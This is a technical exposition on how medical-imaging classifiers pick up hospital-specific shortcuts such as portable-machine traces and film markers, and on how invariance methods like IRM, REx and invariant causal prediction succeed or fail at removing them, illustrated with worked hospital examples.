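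The disease networks had access to information about which hospital a film came from. A network trained to identify the source of a film could pick the right collection out of four 73% of the time from an 8 by 8 pixel patch at the film's centre. The embeddings of the disease networks also separated hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data. Whether the disease networks used this information depended on the disease. Adding training data from a second hospital nearly always improved results for an enlarged heart but often worsened them for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that the networks relied less on hospital information for an enlarged heart because it is easier to see.

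One remedy is to balance the data by discarding films, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower prevalence until the two rates match. In the 47 settings where adding a hospital had done harm, balancing improved on the unbalanced combination in 45, but only 33 of those ended up better than training on one hospital alone. In the other 61 settings, where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26. Part of this harm came from losing data. When the training set size was held fixed, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of all settings instead of 27%.

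### Taking cases and controls from different places

The extreme form of pooling takes all the diseased patients from one source and all the healthy ones from another. Prevalence is then 100% in one and 0% in the other, so anything that distinguishes the sources predicts the disease perfectly. Many developers pooled data this way early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when positive films were scarce. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to find out what the networks learned.

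DeGrave and colleagues assembled two datasets and excluded films of patients lying down from both, which removed one of the most obvious signs of severe illness. Dataset I combined 408 COVID-19 films that others had collected from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative films from NIH. Many published models had used similar data. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer test because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative films all came from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team had published them. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times.

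The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new films from Dataset I but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. (The natural way to measure this loss is from an AUC of 0.5, so a fall from 1 to 0.75 would be a loss of half.) Performance also dropped sharply when networks were trained on Dataset II and tested on Dataset I, so collecting both groups from one region had not solved the problem.

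A drop like this does not prove that a network used shortcuts, because the films from publications may have shown more obvious disease than those of patients who had simply tested positive. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in it, and the drop remained. Simpler networks, which some researchers had thought less prone to shortcuts, did no better.

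The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows, image edges, diaphragm and outline of the heart. The researchers also trained a generative network to turn negative films into convincing positives and the reverse. It changed the whiteness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also altered markers and the borders of the image. The COVID-19 networks usually classified the altered films as the opposite class.

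Neither method proves that a particular marker matters, so DeGrave and colleagues edited films by hand. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative film by about a million (a change of 13.85 in the log-odds) and divided the odds for the positive film by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's odds as much, and only four raised the negative film's odds as much. In another negative film, they moved the shoulders to the upper corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive films, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual films, but the controls make it hard to attribute the changes to the editing itself.

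Whether a shortcut recurs across hospitals depends on how researchers recruit patients. The style of an arrow in a journal figure will not predict COVID-19 at any hospital. But if each hospital in a study took its cases from a COVID-19 ward and its controls from an outpatient clinic, the differences between ward and clinic would track the disease at every hospital. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* raises the possibility that a hospital reserves an X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, and that a network could learn the machine's signature. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that each institution supply both positive and negative cases. That would remove the differences between institutions, but not those between a ward and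 a clinic in the same building. Addressing those requires further assumptions about which patients could have had which scan.

### Why success at a new hospital is not enough

The half of the performance that survived the move to Dataset II could have come from features other than signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or a film's projection in one dataset could still do so in the other. If men were more likely to be positive in both datasets, for example, a network could use sex to improve its predictions in both. The patient's position, which the shoulder experiment had shown to matter, also differed between positive and negative films in a similar way in both datasets.

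DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease. If shortcuts that failed to transfer accounted for half, and shortcuts that did transfer accounted for some of the rest, less than half is left. But they did not measure how much of the half that transferred came from sex, projection or position. For sex and projection, they showed that a network could carry the information to a new hospital, but not that their own network had relied on it there.

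Testing a model at another hospital can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut relates to the disease differently there. Such tests work well for shortcuts created by pooling data, as Zech and colleagues' results in Indiana show, because a new hospital is unlikely to repeat the accidental pairing of markers and prevalence. They work badly for shortcuts created by triage and treatment. On the NIH films, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' networks had an AUC of 0.74 for patients with and without drains combined, but 0.66 for those without drains. The combined figure alone would not have revealed this difference.

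A new hospital may also lack the patients for whom a shortcut would matter. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from inpatients on portable machines, whereas all the Indiana films came from outpatients, who can usually stand for a standard film. If a network had learned to raise its estimate of pneumonia risk for portable films, the Indiana test would have included few or no such films to reveal it. A network trained on Mount Sinai films alone had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 39 cases of pneumonia. Testing at more hospitals would measure performance more precisely, but it would reveal reliance on portable machines or chest drains only if some of those hospitals used them differently.

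## Why training for invariance keeps a stable shortcut

Training for invariance, like testing a model at a new hospital, relies on comparing hospitals. Developers keep each hospital's data separate, and the training procedure penalises features whose relation to the label changes between hospitals. It does not penalise a feature whose relation to the label is the same at every hospital, whether that feature comes from the disease or from the staff's choice of machine.

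The earliest method drops any remaining feature that it cannot show to be necessary, because it was designed to avoid false claims about causes. Its successors were designed to predict well, so they keep any remaining feature that improves prediction.

### When invariance does point to causes

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, works on a list of measured variables instead of pixels. It looks for the direct causes of a target $Y$. If $S^*$ is the set of direct causes, the method assumes that in every environment $e$

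$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

where the function $g$ is the same everywhere, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the causes and has the same distribution everywhere. The other variables can change in any way between environments, but nothing may interfere with how $Y$ itself arises. The method has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, test whether $Y$ has the same distribution given that subset in all environments.
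2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a subset, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it does, step 3 returns no variables outside that set, so the chance of naming a false cause is at most 5%.

In an invented example, dust exposure damages miners' lungs, and the damage makes them cough. Damage equals exposure plus noise, and the cough score equals damage plus noise, with both noise variances equal to 1. Exposure has a variance of 1 at mine A and 4 at mine B. The best predictions of damage are:

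| Variables used | Mine A | Mine B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean, error variance 2 | Mean, error variance 5 | No |
| Exposure | Exposure, error variance 1 | Exposure, error variance 1 | Yes |
| Cough | 2/3 of cough score | 5/6 of cough score | No |
| Both | Average of the two, error variance 1/2 | Average of the two, error variance 1/2 | Yes |

Exposure is the only variable in both passing sets, so the method correctly reports exposure alone. A method that chose the most accurate passing set would also have included coughing. Exposure and coughing pass together because damage leads to coughing in the same way at both mines. If a third mine used a questionnaire that produced noisier cough scores, the best weights there would shift towards exposure and the pair would fail.

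Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, the method finds all the causes if the environments include a separate intervention on every variable except the target. A single environment that disturbs all those variables at once is also enough. If the environments are all alike, the empty set passes the invariance test, so the method identifies no causes.

Researchers may split a single dataset into artificial environments, but only by a variable that the target does not influence. Splitting one hospital's films by machine would break this rule if pneumonia, the target, affects which machine the staff use.

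In diagnosis, the disease causes the image features, so a correct search for the causes of pneumonia among the features of an X-ray should find none. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which programs estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. The marks track age fairly consistently across tissues, but they cannot cause someone to have been born in a particular year, so their stability is not evidence that they are causes.

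### The IRM constraint and its penalties

Testing every subset is impossible with pixels, and a single pixel means little anyway. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore have the network construct its own features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the average loss at hospital $e$, IRM solves

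$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Under this constraint, no hospital could improve on the shared classifier by training its own on the same features. With the usual losses, this requires patients with the same feature values to have the same probability of disease at every hospital.

The constraint is hard to apply directly, because checking each candidate representation means solving a separate training problem for each hospital. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the classifier with multiplication by a fixed number, $w = 1$, and penalises any hospital that would prefer another number:

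$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the network's estimate of the log-odds of disease, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With log loss (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the true label), the gradient at hospital $e$ is the average of $(p(x) - y)\,\Phi(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the predicted probability of disease. A positive value means that the network is overconfident at that hospital and its loss would be lower if all its log-odds were closer to zero. A negative value means the opposite.

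Another approach compares the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, penalise the variance of the average loss between environments:

$$\min_{f} \sum_e R^e(f) + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

If a network relies on a feature that works better at some hospitals than others, its loss will usually differ between hospitals. The penalty then pushes it towards features that work equally well everywhere.

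Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRMv1 on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The label showed whether the digit was above 4, but they flipped it at random in 25% of cases, so the shape could predict it with at most 75% accuracy. The colour disagreed with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test. Ordinary training (ERM) reached 87% accuracy in training and 17% in the test, because the network had mainly learned the colour. IRMv1 reached 71% in training and 67% in the test.

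That success depended on the colour disagreeing with the label at different rates in the two training environments, 20% and 10%. If the rate had been 15% in both, the colour would have satisfied the constraint, and IRM would have used it.

### Three hospitals with the same practice

The same thing can happen with portable X-ray machines. Suppose that three hospitals have identical practices, and half of the patients at each have the disease. A lesion is visible in 75% of the diseased patients and 25% of the healthy ones. Staff use the portable machine for 80% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the lesion and the choice of machine are independent. For every 1,000 patients, each hospital then has:

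| Lesion | Machine | Diseased | Healthy | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Portable | 300 | 25 | 92% |
| Yes | Standard | 75 | 100 | 43% |
| No | Portable | 100 | 75 | 57% |
| No | Standard | 25 | 300 | 8% |

A predictor that uses only the lesion gives probabilities of 75% and 25% and has a log loss of 0.562. One that uses only the machine gives 80% and 20%, with a loss of 0.500. One that uses both gives the probabilities in the table and has a loss of 0.415. One that gives everyone 50% has a loss of 0.693.

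All four predictors satisfy the IRM constraint. The probabilities in the table are correct at each hospital, so changing them would not lower the loss at any hospital. The IRMv1 gradient is zero for the same reason, so the penalty is zero for any $\lambda$. The variance penalty is also zero, since the loss is 0.415 at all three hospitals. Neither the constraint nor the penalties rule out the machine, so IRM selects the same predictor as ERM, the one with the lowest loss, which uses both features.

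On the same data, invariant causal prediction would instead report no causes, because all four subsets pass its invariance test, including the empty one. It would name no false causes, but it would also give a developer no features to build a classifier from.

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the training environments must differ enough, and that two random subsets of one dataset do not. With respect to the lesion and the machine, the three hospitals are random subsets of one large hospital. If staff also wrote notes on the films, and the notes correlated with the disease differently at each hospital, IRM could discard the notes but still keep the machine as a predictor. A developer who saw that IRM had removed one shortcut might wrongly assume it had removed them all.

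If a hospital then starts using the portable machine for everyone, the predictor gives a 92% probability of disease to patients with a lesion and 57% to patients without one. With a cut-off of 50%, it classifies everyone as diseased, and its accuracy is 50%. Its log loss rises to 0.738, worse than predicting 50% for everyone. The predictor based on the lesion alone still has an accuracy of 75% and a log loss of 0.562.

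The combined predictor still ranks patients with a lesion above patients without one, so a new cut-off would restore its accuracy to 75%. But at the original 50% cut-off, its yes-or-no answers had depended only on the machine from the start, because both portable groups scored above 50% and both standard groups scored below it. This could not be seen from its accuracy, which was 80% at all three hospitals.

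### Adding a hospital that does things differently

Suppose a fourth hospital joins the training set. It has the same prevalence and lesion rates as the others, but staff choose the machine by coin toss, so the choice is unrelated to the disease. The probability of disease there is 75% for patients with a lesion and 25% for patients without one, whichever machine took the film.

A classifier that uses both features can no longer be optimal at every hospital. For a lesion on a portable film, the correct prediction is 92% at the first three hospitals and 75% at the fourth. Using the machine alone also fails, because the correct prediction for a portable film is 80% at the first three hospitals and 50% at the fourth. Of all the ways to group the four combinations of lesion and machine, grouping by lesion is the only informative one that satisfies the constraint, so IRM uses the lesion alone.

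The penalties also detect the problem. For the old combined predictor, the IRMv1 gradient is still zero at the first three hospitals but 0.26 at the fourth, where the predictor is overconfident. Its log loss is 0.415 at each of the first three and 0.738 at the fourth, so the variance penalty is no longer zero. A predictor trained with ERM on the pooled data from all four hospitals would give a lesion an 89% probability of disease on a portable film and 53% on a standard one, so its predictions would still depend on the machine.

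One unusual hospital is enough in this example because the data are unlimited and only one shortcut needs removing. Removing it lowers accuracy at the first three hospitals from 80% to 75%, so a developer who judged the model only on new patients from those hospitals would prefer the version with the shortcut.

### What the theory counts as invariant

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed what IRM can achieve with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities everywhere. Each image comes from two groups of hidden features:

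$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ can change, so Rosenfeld and colleagues call $z_c$ invariant and $z_e$ environmental. The function $f$ mixes the features into an image without losing information.

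A feature is thus defined as invariant if its joint distribution with the label is the same everywhere, regardless of how the feature arises. Both groups of features depend on the label in the same way in the equations. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the causal relationships cannot be told apart in advance and that $z_c$ could equally well be a cause of the label.

A portable machine's trace belongs to $z_c$ if every hospital uses the machine in the same way. The theory's goal is the "optimal invariant predictor", which makes the best use of all the features in $z_c$, so it would use the trace along with the lesion. When the theory guarantees that IRM finds this predictor, IRM will therefore keep the stable shortcut.

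Some invariant predictors work better than others at new hospitals. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) constructed a family of environments with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Either feature can predict the label through the same rule in every environment, but no invariant predictor can use both. The loss is always 0.47 with $X_1$, but it ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50 with $X_2$, because $X_2$ is informative for more patients in some environments than in others. If $X_2$ gives the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM chooses it, even though its loss can be higher than that of $X_1$ in other environments.

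### How shortcuts that vary can survive

IRM can also keep shortcuts that do vary between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that if $f$ is linear, the result depends on whether the number of environments exceeds $d_e$, the number of dimensions of the environmental features $z_e$. If it does, then, barring coincidences, any linear representation that satisfies the constraint with an informative classifier ignores $z_e$. If there are $d_e$ or fewer environments and their means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses $z_e$ and has a lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor.

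An example with two hospitals and two shortcuts shows why. Suppose a film's noise and sharpness both correlate with the disease, and we scale each to have a standard deviation of 1 among patients with the same diagnosis. The averages for diseased patients are below, and those for healthy patients are the negatives of these numbers.

| | Noise | Sharpness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
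| Hospital B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The sum of noise and sharpness is stable, though neither feature is stable alone. A network that uses the sum satisfies the constraint and is right for 86% of patients at both hospitals, if half of them have the disease. At a new hospital with averages of −1 and −0.5, it would be right for only 14%. Adding a training hospital with averages of 1 and 1 would solve the problem, because the sum there is 2 and no other combination of the two features is both useful and stable across all three hospitals. A third hospital with averages of 0.75 and 0.75 would not help, since the sum would again be 1.5.

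Each hospital after the first generally removes one dimension of such combinations. With five hospitals and 100 environmental dimensions, 96 remain. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental dimensions than environments. They also proved that, if the combined shortcut is strong enough, a predictor that uses only environmental features and no real signs of disease can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor.

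The guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues can require even more environments. For an input with $d$ dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, it requires about $d - r + d/r$ environments, or 1,090 for 1,000 input dimensions and a rank of 10. They call this result pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Their proof covers only linear representations, and they could not extend it to non-linear ones.

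Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can fail badly in the non-linear case. They constructed a network that uses only invariant features on images resembling the training environments, but uses all features, including shortcuts, on other images. In training, its predictions almost exactly match those of the optimal invariant predictor. With 100 environmental dimensions, under one version of their bound, the two differ on at most about 4 training images in a million, and the IRM penalty is correspondingly tiny. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, the network behaves almost entirely like an ERM model. If the correlation between shortcuts and labels is reversed strongly enough there, the network can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

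The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the network can in effect memorise which images came from training. Images from hospitals with similar equipment and patients may overlap more than that. Still, the result means that a very small penalty does not prove that a network has stopped using shortcuts. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended all their theorems to several alternatives to IRM, including the variance penalty.

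### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Developers who say they use IRM normally use IRMv1, and the two can give different answers. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the network's outputs by the same number would improve its predictions for a hospital. A network that is overconfident about some patients and underconfident about others can pass this check if the two errors cancel.

Kamath and colleagues found a case of this in a simplified version of the coloured digits, with one binary feature for shape and another for colour. In hospital terms, suppose the lesion is misleading for 10% of patients at both hospitals, and the machine's trace for 20% at hospital 1 and 25% at hospital 2. The labels are 1 for diseased and −1 for healthy, and the loss is half the squared error, so the ideal score for a group of patients is its average label.

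The true IRM solution ignores the machine and gives 0.8 to every patient with a lesion. With a very large penalty weight, IRMv1 prefers another solution:

| Patients | Ideal score, hospital 1 | Ideal score, hospital 2 | IRMv1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, portable machine | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.956 |
| Lesion, standard machine | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.294 |

The scores for patients without a lesion mirror these, with the signs reversed. At both hospitals, the IRMv1 score is slightly too high in the larger group (portable) and much too low in the smaller group (standard). The two errors cancel in the gradient, so the penalty is zero even though the scores are wrong in every row.

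Ordinary training (ERM) would give the same two groups 0.938 and 0.446, so IRMv1 relies more on the machine. When Kamath and colleagues reversed the shortcut so that it was misleading in 90% of cases, the loss was 0.18 for true IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1. The reversal worsened the scores but not the yes-or-no answers, which depended on the lesion for all three methods.

Adding more hospitals would not necessarily help. IRMv1 chooses the same solution no matter how many hospitals we add, as long as the trace is misleading for less than 28% of patients in each one. IRMv1 is more vulnerable when the lesion, the real sign of disease, is more reliable. Solving the equations for squared loss shows that extra solutions of this type exist only if the lesion is misleading for less than about 15% of patients. At 25%, as in the original coloured digits and the four-hospital example, IRMv1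 and IRM agree.

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits. With the original 25% of labels flipped, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. With 10% flipped, the two were about equal, although the theory had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse. They also criticised the original comparison by Arjovsky and colleagues, which used test results to choose the settings for IRMv1 but not for ERM. A developer cannot choose settings this way for a hospital whose films are not yet available.

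With limited data, sampling error can also leave no informative predictor exactly invariant. Even if a lesion is misleading for exactly 25% of patients everywhere, samples from three hospitals might give 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. In an example with differences of this size, Kamath and colleagues found that the strict form of the IRMv1 constraint left only the predictor that gives every patient the same score. A moderate penalty weight avoids this, but they knew of no principled way to choose the weight.

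### Later methods and their assumptions

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, return to choosing among measured variables. They note that the method of Peters and colleagues is so cautious that it often reports no variables at all. Their alternative gives each possible set of variables $S$ a probability:

$$p(S \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(S) \prod_{e}\prod_{i} \frac{g(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei}^S)}{p_e(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei}^S)}$$

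Here $p(S)$ is the probability of the set $S$ before seeing the data, $g$ is the prediction rule estimated from all hospitals together, and $p_e$ is the rule estimated from hospital $e$ alone. If a set predicts the outcome differently at different hospitals, the pooled rule fits worse than the separate ones, and the set's probability falls.

Wu and colleagues give hospitals as an example and hope that the method will find biological mechanisms instead of artefacts of local practice. They assume that the variables have different distributions at different hospitals, and that some set of these variables predicts the outcome in the same way at every hospital. Their proof that the method finds the right set also requires that no other set predicts the outcome in the same way everywhere.

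A stable shortcut violates the last assumption. In the example with three identical hospitals, the pooled and separate rules are the same for every set, so all the ratios equal 1 and the probabilities stay at their starting values. The unchanged probabilities are a useful warning that IRM does not provide. With the fourth hospital, the method would rule out the machine, but it would still not choose between the lesion and the empty set, because the prevalence is the same everywhere, which makes the empty set invariant too.

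*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) addresses the problem that useful features may be effects of the label. In its setting, one person publishes a prediction rule and another responds by changing some of the variables. For example, a driver might choose a different colour of car to get cheaper insurance, without becoming less likely to make a claim. The rule should use only variables that remain informative after such changes.

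Kühne and colleagues' solution is the "stable blanket". It contains the label's direct causes and any direct effects that nobody can manipulate and that are not downstream of a manipulated effect. It also contains the other direct causes of those effects. They prove that predictions from the stable blanket are at least as accurate as predictions from the causes alone, under every intervention they allow.

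The lesion would belong to the stable blanket for pneumonia. The portable trace would belong too if severe pneumonia leads staff to use the portable machine and no hospital could ever adopt a different policy, because the trace would then be a stable effect. If a hospital could start using the machine for everyone, the trace is open to manipulation and does not belong. Kühne and colleagues assume that the person making the predictions knows which variables others can change, but that person could not learn this from three hospitals with the same policy.

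Kühne and colleagues also propose a method for cases where the causal graph is unknown. It searches the training data for sets of variables that are both invariant and predictive. They tested it on a tunnel with a coloured light source and light sensors at three positions. The task was to predict a binary label derived from one of the infrared sensors, while an opponent could alter the two sensors at the far position. Using data from three training environments, the method selected the light settings and the two sensors at the middle position, and left out the sensors that the opponent could alter. No alternative had lower error, except under the weakest interventions. They caution that a set that is invariant in training may not stay invariant after deployment, even with unlimited data.

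Requiring invariance can also discard real signs of disease, as a medical version of one of their counterexamples shows. Suppose that a lesion is always accurate on a standard film but misleading for 10% of patients on a portable one, and that hospitals may allocate the machines however they like. How well the lesion or the machine type predicts disease then depends on each hospital's allocation. If half of the patients have the disease, the only invariant prediction is 50% for everyone, which has a mean squared error of 0.25. A predictor that relies entirely on the lesion on standard films, and on portable ones predicts a 90% chance of disease with a lesion and 10% without, has an error of at most 0.09 at every hospital.

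## How differences in prevalence change what each invariance test rejects

The invented hospitals that had the same policy on portable machines also had the same disease prevalence. Prevalence often differs between real hospitals. For example, the pneumonia label was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Such a shift changes the statistics of every feature associated with the disease, including real signs of it. Developers must therefore choose which statistics should stay constant, and that choice determines which features survive.

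### Three definitions of invariance

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) compares the criteria that most methods use. Let $\phi(X)$ be the features a network computes from an image $X$, $Y$ the label, and $P_e$ the probabilities at site $e$.

- Marginal invariance: the features have the same distribution at every site, so $P_e(\phi(X))$ does not depend on $e$.
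- Class-conditional invariance: the features have the same distribution at every site among diseased patients, and also among healthy ones, so $P_e(\phi(X) \mid Y)$ does not depend on $e$.
- Predictive invariance: patients with the same features have the same probability of disease at every site, so $P_e(Y \mid \phi(X))$ does not depend on $e$. IRM belongs to this family.

Developers often pursue marginal invariance through adversarial training, as in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025). A small trainable layer converts a foundation model's embeddings into new features, which feed both a disease classifier and a classifier that predicts which hospital each patch came from. A "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the hospital classifier's corrections before they reach the trainable layer, so training changes the features to make the hospital harder to identify.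 If no classifier could identify the hospital better than chance, the features would have the same distribution at every hospital. The same technique gives class-conditional invariance if developers apply it to diseased and healthy patients separately.

The pathology researchers first balanced their slides by disease and hospital. Without this balancing, a network can lower the hospital classifier's accuracy by discarding signs of any disease that is more common at one hospital.

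### Two hospitals that assign machines by risk

In an invented example, hospitals A and B both X-ray their high-risk patients on a portable machine and their low-risk patients on a fixed one. At both hospitals, 80% of the high-risk patients and 20% of the low-risk patients have the disease. But half of A's patients are high-risk, compared with 10% of B's, so the prevalence is 50% at A and 26% at B (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). A lesion is visible in 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy ones, whatever the hospital or machine.

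| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all films with the lesion | 50% | 38% |
| Share of all films from the portable machine | 50% | 10% |
| Lesion among the diseased / the healthy | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% |
| Portable machine among the diseased / the healthy | 80% / 20% | 31% / 3% |
| Probability of disease with / without the lesion | 75% / 25% | 51% / 10% |
| Probability of disease on the portable / fixed machine | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |

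Marginal invariance rejects both features because both are less common at B. Class-conditional invariance rejects only the machine. Predictive invariance accepts the machine but rejects the lesion taken alone, because patients with the lesion have lower odds of disease at B. The lesion triples the odds at both hospitals, but the odds without it are lower at B.

The lesion and the machine together also satisfy predictive invariance. At either hospital, the probability of disease is 92%, 57%, 43% or 8%, depending on the combination of lesion and machine, the same as at the three hospitals with identical practices. IRM would choose this pair of features because it has the lowest loss. In the earlier example IRM merely permitted the shortcut, but here it rules out any predictor that uses the lesion without the machine. Adding more hospitals with different shares of high-risk patients would not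 help, as long as they all followed the same rule for assigning machines.

Now suppose the choice of machine depends directly on the disease. Staff at both hospitals use the portable machine for 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones, and prevalence is still 50% at A and 26% at B. Class-conditional invariance now accepts the machine as well as the lesion. Predictive invariance rejects both, since the probability of disease given a portable film, for example, is 80% at A and 58% at B. It even rejects a network that ignores the image, because the best constant prediction is 50% at A and 26% at B.

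The next table lists the features that each criterion accepts, including in the two earlier examples with equal prevalence.

| Situation | Marginal | Class-conditional | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prevalence, same use of the machine everywhere | Lesion, machine or both | Lesion, machine or both | Lesion, machine or both |
| Equal prevalence, one hospital chooses the machine by coin toss | Lesion or machine, but not both together | Lesion | Lesion |
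| Different prevalence, machine depends on risk group | Neither | Lesion | Machine, alone or with the lesion |
| Different prevalence, machine depends on disease in the same way everywhere | Neither | Lesion, machine or both | Neither |

No criterion selects only the lesion in every row. With the coin toss, marginal invariance accepts the machine by itself, because half of the films at every hospital are portable, even though the hospitals use the machine differently.

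### Matching the criterion to the causal structure

The statistics alone do not determine which feature is the sign of disease. In the mining example, dust exposure followed the same statistical pattern as the portable machine in the risk-group example. It predicted lung damage in the same way at both mines, but its distribution among miners with the same damage differed between the mines. Unlike the machine, exposure was a cause of the damage, so predictive invariance correctly kept it.

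Wang and Veitch work out which criterion suits which causal structure. One of their examples is a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs from 11 clinics in Thailand, where room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the images. Nurses might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, which would associate lighting with disease. Wang and Veitch assume that a hidden common cause links such nuisance factors to the label, and that only the distribution of this common cause varies between sites. They prove that a representation unaffected by the nuisance factors then satisfies:

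- class-conditional invariance if the label causes the features, as in diagnosis;
- predictive invariance if the features cause the label and the hidden cause affects the label only through them;
- marginal invariance if the features cause the label and the hidden cause also affects it directly.

Their example of the last structure is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Cheerful people may write more upbeat reviews and give more "helpful" votes, and the share of cheerful people may differ between books and electronics.

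The risk-group example fits the diagnostic structure because risk causes both the disease and the choice of machine, and only the share of high-risk patients varies. Class-conditional invariance is therefore appropriate, and it selects the lesion. When the machine depends on the disease in the same way everywhere, both the lesion and the machine pass the test. The theorem guarantees that features unaffected by the machine will pass, but not that other features will fail.

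To test the importance of causal structure, Wang and Veitch used two binary features and four training environments whose share of negative labels ranged from 10% to 90%. One feature agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The other agreed 80 to 95% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. IRMv1 relied on this unstable feature, and its test accuracy, calculated from the scores it learned, was about 43%. A version that first weighted every environment to the same prevalence did not use the unstable feature and reached 75%.

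The researchers then reversed one arrow, so that the stable feature caused the label, and left the rates of agreement unchanged. IRMv1 worked, but the weighted version gave every case a score of zero because weighting had made the relation between the stable feature and the label differ between environments. Many developers routinely balance their classes without saying so, and Wang and Veitch point out that balancing changes the causal structure the method assumes.

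*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that no single independence condition on the features, the nuisance attribute and the label is valid for every type of shift, even with only one nuisance attribute.

### Removing real differences in disease

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so removing everything that identifies a hospital can remove medically useful information. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) make this objection about demographic groups in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, but the mathematics is the same for hospitals. They note that nobody would want a breast cancer classifier to return positive results equally often for men and women.

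If a yes-or-no test satisfies marginal invariance, meaning that it is positive equally often in two groups, its error rates in those groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. Prevalence is 50% at hospital A and 26% at hospital B, a difference of 24 percentage points. A perfect test would be positive at those rates, which violates marginal invariance. A test that was positive for 38% of patients at both hospitals would satisfy it, but would miss the disease in at least 12% of all patients at A and give false alarms to at least 12% of all patients at B.

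Even a perfect diagnosis gives some information about which hospital a film came from. If A and B contribute equal numbers of films, guessing A for every diseased patient and B for every healthy one is right 62% of the time. Petersen and colleagues show in a simulation that such guesses become more accurate as more diagnoses differ in prevalence. A network whose features can be used to identify the hospital therefore does not necessarily detect equipment.

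Class-conditional invariance avoids this problem but has a similar one when severity differs between hospitals. If A's patients arrived later in their illness than B's, the lesion would be visible in more of A's diseased patients and the criterion would reject it, as in the earlier ultrasound example. To satisfy the criterion, a network would have to discard the lesion or use information about the hospital to treat similar films from A and B differently. Petersen and colleagues give another case, in which breast or fatty tissue makes the disease harder to see in one group. A good model should be less confident there, but the criterion requires its scores to have the same distribution in both groups.

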